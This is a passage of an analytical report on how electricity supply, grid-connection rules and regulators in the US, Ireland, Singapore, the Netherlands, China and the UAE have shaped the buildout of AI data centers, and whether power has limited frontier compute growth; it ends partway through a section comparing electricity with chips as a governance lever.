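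On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the amendment by two votes to one. It found that PJM had not proved that Susquehanna needed special terms instead of PJM's standard connection agreement, but did not rule on who should pay. Willie Phillips, then FERC's chair, dissented, warning that the decision would harm reliability and national security. FERC upheld the result in April 2025. The original 300 MW remained in place, and FERC took up the wider questions in the co-location case that led to its December 2025 order.

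Talen and Amazon had already changed their plan by then. In June 2025 they announced a contract for 1,920 MW through 2042, four times the amount FERC had refused. Talen would sell the electricity, PPL would deliver it over the public grid, and Amazon would pay transmission charges like other customers. The companies planned to rearrange the lines in spring 2026 and reach the full amount by 2032. Talen expected about $18 billion in revenue over the life of the contract.

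So FERC's refusal changed how Amazon gets the power and what it pays, but did not keep Amazon from getting it. If the whole $140 million had applied to the 480 MW in dispute, it would have been about $290,000 per megawatt a year, or 2.5% of the $11.6 million Microsoft pays Nebius for each megawatt of computing. Amazon could easily afford that. Neither version of the deal added any generation. Once Amazon takes its full 1,920 MW, PJM will need other plants to supply the customers who used to rely on about three-quarters of Susquehanna's output.

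### New reactors: contracts and options

AI companies have also backed reactor designs that are smaller than today's large plants or use coolants other than water. A firm order would commit a buyer to pay for a particular plant that the developer has decided to build. Very few of these deals go that far:

| Companies | Capacity | Commitment | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Kairos and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | 50 MW | TVA has agreed to buy the power | 2030 |
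| Google and Kairos, later plants | 450 MW | Framework for future contracts | By 2035 |
| Meta and TerraPower, two reactors | 690 MW | Meta helps fund development | As early as 2032 |
| Meta and TerraPower, up to six more | 2,100 MW | Option | By 2035 |
| Meta and Oklo | 1,200 MW | Meta pays in advance for some power | First phase 2030, all by 2034 |
| Amazon, X-energy and Energy Northwest | 320 MW, or 960 MW if expanded | Amazon funds early work and may buy the power | Early 2030s |
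| Amazon, X-energy and AEP | 960 MW | Amazon buys if the project goes ahead | No decision to build |

Only the 50 MW reactor in Tennessee, less than 1% of the total, has a conventional purchase contract. The AEP project in Indiana was announced in October 2026. Amazon would pay enough under a long-term contract to cover building and operating the plant, but only if the companies develop it, according to Walton (2026), in *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*.

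The early money still matters because it pays for design and licensing work that banks rarely finance. The planned opening dates are more doubtful. Georgia's two newest large reactors opened about seven years late, even though the NRC had already certified their design.

### Megawatts by year

The table below shows the total new supply at the end of each year if every project meets its current target. It includes Palisades because its power reaches the same grid. It leaves out existing output, reactors that are only options, and reactors with no target date.

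Companies have not published a yearly schedule for the upgrades. The figures for 2028 and 2029 count one average Google upgrade. For 2030, Google expects its restart and upgrades to supply nearly a quarter of a 5 GW federal goal, or about 1,250 MW. Subtracting the Duane Arnold restart leaves 635 MW for the upgrades. The 2032 figure covers all of Google's upgrades, and the 2035 figure adds Meta's and Amazon's.

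| End of year | Restarts | Upgrades | New reactors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 2027 | 1,640 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 1,640 MW |
| 2028 | 1,640 MW | 80 MW | 0 MW | 1,720 MW |
| 2029 | 2,255 MW | 80 MW | 0 MW | 2,335 MW |
| 2030 | 2,255 MW | 635 MW | 50 MW | 2,940 MW |
| 2032 | 2,255 MW | 986 MW | 740 MW | 3,981 MW |
| 2035 | 2,255 MW | 1,639 MW | 2,710 MW | 6,604 MW |

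By the end of 2030, Crane and the upgrades in PJM would cover roughly 5% of the 30 GW that PJM expects data centers to add to its peak.

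## What happened in countries that restricted connections or had power to spare?

A developer that cannot get power in one American state can try another. In Ireland or Singapore, one national authority sets the terms, so a developer has to meet them, wait or leave the country. Both countries limited new data centers for years, and the Netherlands ran short of grid capacity for all customers. China and the Gulf states had power available, but developers there still needed advanced chips.

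### Ireland's limits around Dublin

The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's independent energy regulator, changed the rules for connecting data centers on November 23, 2021. EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the transmission system, had warned it about congested lines and a shortage of power plants. CRU directions to grid companies rest on section 34 of the Electricity Regulation Act 1999. A minister's answer in Oireachtas (2024), a record of the Irish parliament, lists what EirGrid had to consider:

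- Whether the site was in a part of the grid that was already short of capacity
- Whether the developer could bring generation or storage at least equal to its demand
- Whether the data center could cut its use when the grid was under strain

This came close to a moratorium, although the minister said that it "did not constitute a moratorium." EirGrid closed most of the just under 30 applications it was considering at the time, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*. It had planned to refuse all new connections in the Dublin area until 2028. It agreed to judge applications case by case only after the head of the state's investment agency intervened, according to Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes*. Local planners also began to cite the grid, rejecting an expansion of Google's Dublin campus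 because the electricity network lacked sufficient capacity, according to The Journal (2024).

Data centers kept using more electricity despite the limits. Their consumption rose 10% in 2025 to 7.7 million megawatt-hours, or 23% of the national total, up from 5% in 2015, according to Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026). The direction applied to new requests, so companies with signed contracts could keep adding computers. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts contracted demand at 2 GW. Average use in 2025 was about 875 MW (7.66 million MWh ÷ 8,760 hours), less than half of that, so existing customers could still increase their use substantially. If a regulator limits only new contracts, demand may keep growing for many years.

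### Gas connections and the 2025 policy

Several operators responded to the 2021 rules by planning their own gas plants, according to The Currency's *Gassed up*. But Ireland's pipeline network also belongs to a state-owned company, Gas Networks Ireland, which stopped signing contracts with data centers after a government policy statement in July 2022. It had already signed contracts with 11. By June 2025 another 15 were waiting for a decision, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025).

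The number of applicants later reached 17. Their combined gas demand could equal that of six 500 MW gas plants, according to Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules*. Those plants would generate 3 GW of electricity, on an island whose peak demand is about 7.5 GW. The CRU has proposed that large new gas customers accept interruptions when the gas network is under strain, in return for a discount.

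The CRU replaced its 2021 direction on December 12, 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) explains the new terms for a data center of 10 megavolt-amperes or more, which is roughly 10 MW:

- The developer must provide generation or storage to match its maximum grid demand, on site or electrically close by, and offer it in the wholesale market.
- The data center cannot start up or expand until that capacity is ready.
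- At least 80% of its yearly electricity must come from additional renewable projects in Ireland, with six years to comply.
- If it breaks these rules, the grid company can reduce its allowance or make its service non-firm.

PJM's rejected plan would have let a data center connect without new capacity. The CRU could set a stricter rule because it regulates Ireland's whole electricity sector and doesn't share authority with state commissions.

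The new policy opened less capacity than developers hoped. EirGrid still considers greater Dublin "fully constrained," partly because of the requirement to bring generation. New generators would add to the short-circuit current, which in Dublin is already more than some circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid thinks 150 to 300 MW could fit around Galway, Limerick and Cork, though many substations there may not be able to take new connections until the mid-2030s. It found interest in another 6 GW.

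So at most about 5% of that interest has an identified place to connect. Even all of that capacity would be too little for the 431 MW AI cluster. EirGrid also warns that the rapid power swings of AI computing could threaten the stability of such a small system.

Three environmental groups are challenging the policy because it lets data centers rely on fossil fuels. The case reached the High Court in November 2026 (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The CRU denies breaching climate law and argues that its main job is to protect the electricity supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026).

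### Singapore's quotas

Singapore paused construction of new data centers in 2019, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*. The government imposed the pause administratively, relying largely on its control of industrial land. In 2023 it awarded 80 MW in a pilot competition (Caillavet, 2025, *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*). DayOne won part of that capacity for a 20 MW site and planned to open the first phase in 2026.

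Singapore ran a second competition for data centre capacity from December 2025 to March 2026 through its Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts investment, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates communications. On August 21 the agencies provisionally allocated 200 MW among four operators, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026). Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia would each get 50 MW on Jurong Island. Southeast Asia Infrastructure reports that there were more than 20 proposals. The agencies will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

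Data centre applicants in Singapore had to get at least half their power from approved green sources and keep their power usage effectiveness at 1.25 or lower at full load, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. The agencies reviewing the proposals also judged each one's strategic and economic value. American large-load tariffs do not allow selection on those grounds.

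The quotas kept new sites small. The two competitions together allocated 280 MW, about two-thirds of what the 431 MW cluster needs. A 50 MW award could power roughly 11,000 to 14,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, depending on whether the quota includes cooling. That is enough to serve many customers but far too little for a frontier training site.

### The Dutch waiting list

In the Netherlands, the limit was grid capacity. TenneT, the national transmission operator, warned in February 2026 that its network in Utrecht, Gelderland and Flevoland was full and that a freeze on new connections could begin by summer, according to Brussels Signal's *Dutch energy grid ‘full’ in three provinces* (2026). The shortage goes well beyond data centers. The national waiting list had grown from 12,000 to 14,000 businesses by late 2025, according to IO+'s *Thousands of companies added to waiting list for power grid*. A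 developers' lobby told members of parliament that about 200,000 planned homes in the three provinces were at risk, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported.

The Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch energy regulator, gives priority for grid capacity to projects that relieve congestion, then to safety services and then to essential public services. Everyone else waits in order of application. A data center has no priority of its own, but it may move up if it applies jointly with a priority customer and reserves the capacity for that customer, according to Slaughter and May's *Grid connection*. A data center that serves only a hospital could therefore go ahead of one that trains a chatbot. Courts are still considering challenges to the framework, and the rules may not become clearer until 2027.

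Grid operators have also asked large customers to use less power at peak times so that others can connect, but few have agreed. Unlike the developers in American flexibility proposals, most of these customers already had a connection and would only be making room for others.

### Did the projects move abroad?

Some companies say they took projects elsewhere. In 2022, after the Irish restrictions, Microsoft was reportedly looking at Britain, Spain and Germany (TechRadar, *Microsoft and Amazon have had to cancel several new data centers*). In 2024 an industry group said the limits were sending big projects to other European countries (The Irish Times, *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries says industry group*). EirGrid had warned of a possible "mass exodus," according to a briefing published in TheStory.ie's *EirGrid’s warning over possible ‘mass exodus’ of data centres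 from Ireland*.

Much of this evidence comes from people who wanted the restrictions lifted. Microsoft and Amazon were expanding across Europe, so a new site in Spain did not necessarily replace one in Ireland. Trevor McGovern of the consulting firm KPMG told Bisnow that developers still strongly preferred established locations and were building farther from central Dublin, which McGovern called "stretching rather than relocation." The 6 GW of interest that EirGrid found in 2026 also suggests that many companies would still build in Ireland if they could connect to the grid.

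Singapore has a more obvious alternative in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, which became a large data center market after the pause. Cheap land and power would have drawn some data centers there anyway.

In Ireland, most pending applications ended, several developers turned to gas, some projects probably went abroad, and companies with old contracts kept growing. Singapore's winning applicants accepted small sites, and most Dutch applicants had to wait. These restrictions reduced new construction where they applied. They probably had a much smaller effect on the world's total computing, because at least some of the construction moved elsewhere and none of the three countries has a large share of the market.

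### China has the power but not enough chips

China had 4.01 terawatts of generating capacity by the end of May 2026, about 1.7 times that of the United States and the European Union combined (Aris, *China becomes first country to pass 4TW of power generation capacity*, 2026). It added 160 GW in the first half of the year. The China Electricity Council, a trade body, expected it to add 400 GW over the full year (Yicai Global, *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half*, 2026), which is about 30% of total US generating capacity.

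Most of the additions are renewable, so the headline figure overstates how much steady power they provide. Even if they averaged only 20% of their rated output, they would supply 80 GW, nearly four times the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected American data centers to add in 2026. A data center would still need storage or other plants to turn that average into constant power.

State planning also helps deliver power to customers. Lines that carry electricity from western China to the east had reached 340 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, according to China Services Info's *China records historic green power shift*. The government has also encouraged data centers to locate in the west. In Guizhou, a southwestern province with several large sites, electricity use by internet data services rose 95% in 2025, S&P Global reports.

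Chips are a harder problem than electricity for Chinese developers. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese manufacturers have struggled to produce enough substitutes. A company with plenty of electricity can make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, but it still has to obtain them. Removing the wait for power therefore helps a Chinese developer less than it would help an American company with NVIDIA chips in storage.

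### The Gulf needs American export approval

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) can offer land, power and state money. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project that the state-backed company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and others.

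The campus also needed American permission to import chips. The first licenses came in October 2025 and went to American customers such as Oracle for use in the UAE (Bloomberg, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*, 2025). On November 19, the Commerce Department let G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi company, buy up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each (Soliman, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026). This license limited G42 much more than electricity did. If each chip is one GPU and needs as much power as the newer Vera Rubin, G42's allowance would use about 150 MW (35,000 × 4.31 kW), or 3% of the campus's planned power.

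The Commerce Department loosened its export licensing rules for shipments to the UAE on July 14, 2026. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), companies can now send more without a license, potentially significantly more. Some authorizations require the recipient and every end user to be on an approved list, so the department still decides who can get chips that way.

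At full size, the UAE campus could use as much as a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). War has been a more immediate problem. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Iranian attacks, the government began replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 MW to operate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

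### Would a training cluster leave more easily?

The Dublin sites mostly store and process data for businesses and internet users. Cloud companies prefer to keep several sites close together so that one can take over if another fails, which helps explain why 97% of Ireland's data centers are in the Dublin area. The same preference gives developers a reason to move to the edge of the city instead of to Galway or Spain.

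No customer waits for each result while a model trains, so the site can be far from users. New Carlisle, Abilene and Memphis were not major data center hubs before AI companies chose them. If Ireland refused a 431 MW training cluster, its owner could probably build it in another country with little loss beyond the delay. Frontier training should therefore be easier to move than the cloud services that Ireland restricted. Answering users' questions is probably harder to move than training but easier than those cloud services. A short network delay matters little for a long answer, but some customers need their data to stay in the country.

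Leaving the United States would be harder. A company with a gigawatt cluster would need a country that can supply that much power and is safe enough for tens of billions of dollars in equipment. It may also need American permission to send the chips there, which it would not need to move from Ohio to Texas. Stricter connection rules in one state would therefore push training mostly into other states. A national limit would push some of it abroad, but only to countries where the US government allowed the chips to go.

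## Has electricity held back the growth of frontier compute?

A shortage of grid connections matters for AI only if it makes companies run fewer chips. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast how much power AI would need through 2030 if its growth continued. By late 2026, enough new capacity was running to check the early part of that forecast.

### What forecasters expected

The forecast for single training runs starts from the amount of computing in the largest ones, which has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Power has grown more slowly, because longer runs spread the work over more days and newer chips do more work per watt:

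Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

EPRI expected training runs to lengthen by 10–20% a year and efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the midpoints of those ranges imply that power demand grows about 2.6-fold a year (4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.425)). Random draws from the ranges gave 2.2- to 2.9-fold. The largest runs needed 100–150 MW in 2025, so EPRI expected them to need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

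This is a forecast of what developers would want. Epoch AI says it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply so much power, and that the upper end may not be feasible.

For AI as a whole, EPRI started from about 10 GW of capacity worldwide and assumed that half was in the United States. It then tried several growth rates:

| Basis | Annual growth assumed | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
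| Installed NVIDIA chips, after efficiency gains | 64% | 60 GW |
| Aggressive expansion of chip production | 70% | 70 GW |
| Spending by the largest cloud companies, at its 2025 pace | 40% | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of that spending | 5% | 30 GW |

Other forecasts were higher. Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, two years earlier than in most of EPRI's scenarios. In July 2026, Ostrovsky forecast up to 100 GW for 2030 if the trend continued. That month, BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast for all American data centers by 52%, to 118 GW, in *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026).

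### What was running in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. Most are in the United States. Even if a quarter of the capacity were abroad, the American sites would have about 15 GW, three times EPRI's starting figure of 5 GW. At 70% a year, the fastest growth rate in the table, EPRI's figure would have reached only about 10 GW by then.

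Much of that gap probably arose because EPRI's starting figure was too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, three times what EPRI had assumed a few months earlier. By then, companies had bought chips equal to about 20 million NVIDIA H100s, which would need 30 GW at EPRI's 1.5 kW per H100. If Epoch AI also calculated capacity from chip sales, its total includes chips that were still waiting for power.

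Growth since then looks close to what EPRI expected. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the sites it tracked in September 2026 held about 44% of the world's AI computing. Scaling up the 20.4 GW by that share suggests a worldwide total of 40 to 50 GW, or growth of one-third to two-thirds in a year. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI added sites after September and older chips use more power for the same computing.

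Growth at the largest sites has not slowed. New Carlisle led Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) on November 6, but xAI's Colossus 2 had overtaken it by the end of the month, with 1,246 MW of computing equipment. Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, nearly 15 times that of the leading site in September 2024. The leading site's computing power therefore doubled about every seven months, the same pace Epoch AI had measured through the spring of 2026.

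The record for power at a single site has doubled more slowly, every ten months. AI chips have become roughly 40% more efficient each year, which matches the difference between the two rates. A limit on megawatts therefore slows the growth of computing less than it slows construction, as long as companies can get new chips.

EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest training run would need roughly 450 to 750 MW by the end of 2026, which each of the five largest campuses could supply. Actual runs may have grown more slowly than the campuses. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ operations, while EPRI estimated 4 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025. Ostrovsky's figure is rounded, but it doesn't suggest that developers have outgrown their sites. Developers also use much of their computing for experiments and for answering users.

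Training runs of 4 GW or more would be harder to place at a single site. The largest planned campus that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.7 GW, including cooling, in 2028. A developer could reduce the power needed at each site by splitting a run between campuses, as Google has done with its Gemini models, but the total power would stay the same.

### Which input is in short supply?

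An input is a binding constraint if one more unit of it would raise output while more of the other inputs would not. Suppose a company owns chips that need 500 MW but has only 400 MW of power. Another megawatt would let it run more chips, while another chip would sit unused, so power is the binding constraint. If its chips needed only 300 MW, the binding constraint would be chips.

A Stanford course page applies a simpler version of this idea. It lists annual growth of 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity, and concludes that energy is the main constraint. Growth rates alone can't establish this, because an input that grows slowly doesn't limit computing until companies have used up the spare supply.

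*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes the most direct claim, that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. If so, electricity limited how much computing those companies could do at the time, but CSIS does not say how many chips were idle.

Company leaders have made similar statements. Gillett quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saying that the company would build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it," and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang predicting that every future data center will be "power-limited." Both companies would benefit from faster permits and cheaper grid connections, so spending is better evidence than these statements. Developers have paid more for on-site gas plants so they could start sooner, which makes little sense unless power was delaying their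 sites.

Chips and memory were scarce too. *Ten things I'm thinking about AI part 2* (2025), a blog post, cites a reported $500 billion backlog of orders at NVIDIA. It also reports that SK Hynix had sold all the high-bandwidth memory it could make through 2026. AI chips need this memory to supply them with data. These orders show strong demand, but customers may be ordering for buildings that won't have power for another year.

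**Capital.** The four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, up 84% in a year, and projections based on company guidance put 2026 at $600–700 billion (Quartz, 2026). The projected increase of 45–69% is above the 40% in EPRI's spending scenario. But money was getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending at five large companies to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, though in August it still judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers.

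**Construction.** Two project executives told reporters that skilled tradespeople were in very short supply, according to index.vn's *Billions cannot buy time*. Construction limits often overlap with power limits, since a site short of electricians or switchgear may have a grid connection it can't use.

Companies try to have all of these inputs arrive together. A developer that expects power in 2027 orders chips for 2027 and raises the money to pay for them. When the plan works, there is little excess of any input, so adding more of only one would achieve little. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* says cloud companies kept using phrases such as "capacity constrained" with investors, but these could refer to any of the inputs.

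### Did the largest campuses open on time?

Three American campuses on EPRI's 2025 list were due to get first power by the end of 2026, and all three got it in the year announced. New Carlisle started with about 450 MW in June 2025, as planned. Stargate Abilene had its first 200 MW by late December 2025, and Fairwater Wisconsin started in April 2026. Stargate UAE, also on the list, was due to start with 200 MW by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI projected that the campus would begin computing in December.

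Reaching full scale took longer than expected. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five campuses would reach 1 GW, including cooling. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates and adds Fairwater Wisconsin, which had a forecast for its first phase:

| Campus | First computing | Milestone forecast in November 2025 | Later estimate |
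|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 | 1 GW in January 2026 | Passed 1 GW by late March |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | October 2025 | 1 GW in February 2026 | Passed 1 GW between April and early November |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | October 2025 | About 1 GW in March 2026 | About 760 MW in late November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | October 2025 | 1 GW in May 2026 | About 810 MW in late November |
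| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | September 2025 | 1 GW in July 2026 | At full size, about 1.2 GW, by early November |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | April 2026 | First phase in March 2026 | First phase running by mid-April |

The delays range from about a month to more than half a year. Prometheus looks the furthest behind, with about the same computing power in late November as in late May. Fairwater Atlanta may simply be smaller than Epoch AI first thought, since it has roughly the computing power that a later forecast expected by mid-June.

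Epoch AI's milestones give dates but no causes, so they cannot show how much of each delay came from electricity. The dates are also partly inferred. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and sets a later date if cooling or power equipment is missing. A fully equipped building still waiting for power from its utility could look operational from above. Estimates can also change a lot. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 GW in April 2026, and a revised edition cut that to 0.3 GW.

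Power is not always the stated cause of delays. Microsoft itself paused later work on Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. At the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer promised the first building for the second half of 2026. The satellite analysis firm SynMax estimated it would not be ready before December 2027, and project executives blamed a shortage of skilled workers. OpenAI and Oracle said the work was on schedule. Project Jupiter, another Stargate site, has a clearer power problem because its fuel cells still need an air permit and a gas pipeline.

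The short delays above understate the effect of power on developers in general, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely. A project that never broke ground because the utility refused to supply it would not appear in the table.

### Counting late and canceled projects

Broader counts show many more delays. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers due to open that year, with a combined demand of 16 GW. It expected 30–50% of them to open late or not at all (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). If the affected projects are of average size, they account for 5 to 8 GW of that demand.

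Sightline compared data centers' announced opening dates with signs of construction. It found about 5 GW under construction and up to 11 GW with no visible work, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so the estimate that 5 to 8 GW will be delayed may be too low. TechSpot attributes the delays mainly to difficulty getting electrical equipment and power. Axios describes the count as worldwide, while TechSpot describes it as American, so it is hard to compare with national totals.

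Two other counts gave similar shares:

- SynMax used satellite images and found about 40% of American projects due in 2026 on course to miss their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.
- Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) reports the range in its title, from a study with the financial firm Marex.

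All of these figures date from the first half of the year, so they are partly predictions. They also measure delay against the developers' own promises, and a developer who wants tenants or investors has reason to promise an early date.

Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed since January 2026, 76 of which were directly linked to local opposition (Mills, 2026, *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns*). That leaves only ten for all other causes, including a lack of power. Residents may oppose a data center because they expect higher electricity bills, but the obstacle is then local consent rather than a shortage of power. The count does not show how much capacity was lost.

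Meanwhile, developers announced far more capacity than they delayed. BloombergNEF found that the American data center pipeline grew by 101 GW between December 2025 and July 2026. Most of that capacity may never open. At AEP Ohio, 15% of requests became contracts. If the same share of the new pipeline opened, it would add about 15 GW, roughly twice Sightline's upper estimate of delayed capacity.

### The case that power is the main limit

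CSIS bases its argument on how much power plants contribute at times of peak demand. It finds that, by this measure, American generating capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. Rated capacity has grown by 172 GW over that period, but much of the growth is wind and solar, which replaced coal plants. PJM credits a coal plant with 84% of its rated capacity and a solar farm with 13%, so replacing 1,000 MW of coal takes about 6,500 MW of solar.

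If there is no spare capacity, each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country, which it admits is rough. For PJM, the capacity auctions support the argument, since the last two fell more than 6 GW short of the reliability requirement.

A second paper, CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt's Law”*, goes further, arguing that power, rather than silicon, now sets the upper limit on new AI computing. In its formula, AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. Because efficiency also counts, the limit is less rigid than the paper suggests. With chip efficiency improving by 40% a year, a company with a fixed 1 GW could nearly double its computing in two years, though it would have to buy new chips to replace its old ones.

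Goldman's Jason Tofsky calls power "probably the forever bottleneck." The bank expects global power demand from data centers to grow by 170% between 2025 and 2030, while new power plants wait about five years to connect to the grid. It warns that companies are borrowing heavily to build before they have secured power, so a delay could leave them with debt and no revenue. This is a strong argument about financial risk, but it is weaker as an explanation of the cancellations Goldman counted, because most of them resulted from local opposition.

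### Is generation or delivery short?

Gillett agrees that companies cannot get enough electricity but argues that the country has enough and the shortage is in grid connections, because the queue leaves some of the most valuable projects stuck behind less important ones. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin similarly blames local bottlenecks that appear when campuses grow faster than the grid around them.

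The Duke study's finding of 76 GW of room for flexible customers supports this view, as does the speed of the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's records and forecasts, the campuses it tracked in 2025 take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, while a standard large connection often takes three to seven years. These companies evidently found faster sites, applied early or generated their own power.

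Grid connections are the shortage in some regions, but PJM would be short of power plants at peak demand even with a perfect connection process. Gillett's argument therefore works less well there. It works only if data centers agree to cut their power use at those times, and FERC rejected PJM's plan to require those cuts.

### Can rich buyers solve the problem?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) predicts that power will delay construction by months, not years. Its main reason is that chips cost about ten times as much as power, so AI companies could afford electricity even if its price tripled. The essay also argues that American power supply stopped growing because demand did, so the industry has not yet tried very hard to expand.

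The essay then looks for 100 GW by 2030:

- **Gas:** GE Vernova and Siemens could together make more than 200 GW of turbines by then. The United States has accounted for 20–40% of these companies' revenue, and planners credit gas plants with about 80% of their capacity. That leaves 32 to 64 GW (200 × 0.2 to 0.4 × 0.8), some of which other customers will buy.
- **Solar:** Five more years at the 2024 pace would add 200 GW of panels, which the essay reduces to 40 GW of dependable supply. Data centers would have to share this too.
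- **Flexible demand:** The Duke study's 76 to 126 GW would cover most or all of the need.

Turbines and solar panels might reach 100 GW together, but only if data centers got nearly all of them and manufacturers sold an unusually large share in the United States. The total therefore depends on more factory expansion or flexible data centers. The Duke figure leaves out transmission limits and, according to the essay itself, may be too optimistic.

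The prediction that delays would last months has held up well so far for the richest companies. The delays in the campus table are short, and xAI and OpenAI used on-site gas to start early. But money does not remove every obstacle. Project Jupiter did not get an air permit, and large turbines ordered in 2026 may not arrive until 2031. The prediction also applies only to companies that can outbid others. An AI company that buys a turbine a utility wanted opens its data center sooner, but makes someone else wait.

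Epoch AI has changed its emphasis over time. In its 2024 paper *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, it expected power to be the first constraint on the largest training runs, followed by chip manufacturing. That can still be true even if power has not yet slowed AI much, because companies trying to grow this fast have to reach some limit first.

### When a late campus lowers the national total

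A delay at one campus reduces the country's computing only if the chips meant for it sit idle or are never made, and often they can be used elsewhere. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took over the neighboring 900 MW site. A list of cancellations could include the expansion even though another company is building there. AI companies also rent from competitors, so a developer that is short of power can use a site that a rival has already connected. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic as a user of both of xAI's Memphis data centers.

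If AI capacity grows by 65% a year, near the middle of EPRI's faster scenarios, and chips can't be moved from delayed projects to other sites, a six-month delay to every project would leave the country with about 22% less capacity at any given time than it would otherwise have (1 − 1 ÷ 1.65^0.5). If 40% of capacity were six months late, as SynMax's count might suggest, the loss would be about 9%. Some chips would be used at other sites, which lowers that figure, but counting projects that developers never proposed for lack of power would raise it.

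A loss of 9% is large in gigawatts but small compared with a year's growth, and it would be hard to detect in Epoch AI's estimates, which have much wider margins of error. The growth since 2025 is therefore consistent with a real but modest national slowdown from all causes, of which electricity is only one. That growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that power has stopped AI computing from growing quickly.

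A constant delay lowers the amount of computing without changing how fast it grows, but a lengthening delay also slows growth. If the average wait rose from six months to twelve over a year, capacity would grow by about 28% that year instead of 65%. There is a small hint of lengthening delays at Fairwater Wisconsin, where the first phase opened about a month later than Epoch AI had forecast, and the expected date for the full campus has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

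## Could access to electricity be made conditional on how AI is developed?

The regulators who held up data centers in Texas, Ireland and New Mexico were worried about blackouts, electricity bills, water or pollution, not AI safety. A government could use the same approvals to demand safety tests or better security from AI developers. Researchers looking for a physical way to control AI have mostly studied chips, so chips are a useful comparison.

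### How electricity compares with chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four inputs to AI: data, algorithms, skilled people and computing hardware. They rated how easily outsiders can detect and measure each input, how easily someone can deny access to it, and how few suppliers control it. Hardware rated high on all four criteria, and no other input rated high on any. They did not rate electricity, but the same criteria apply to it:

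| Criterion | AI chips | Electricity for a large site |
|---|---|---|
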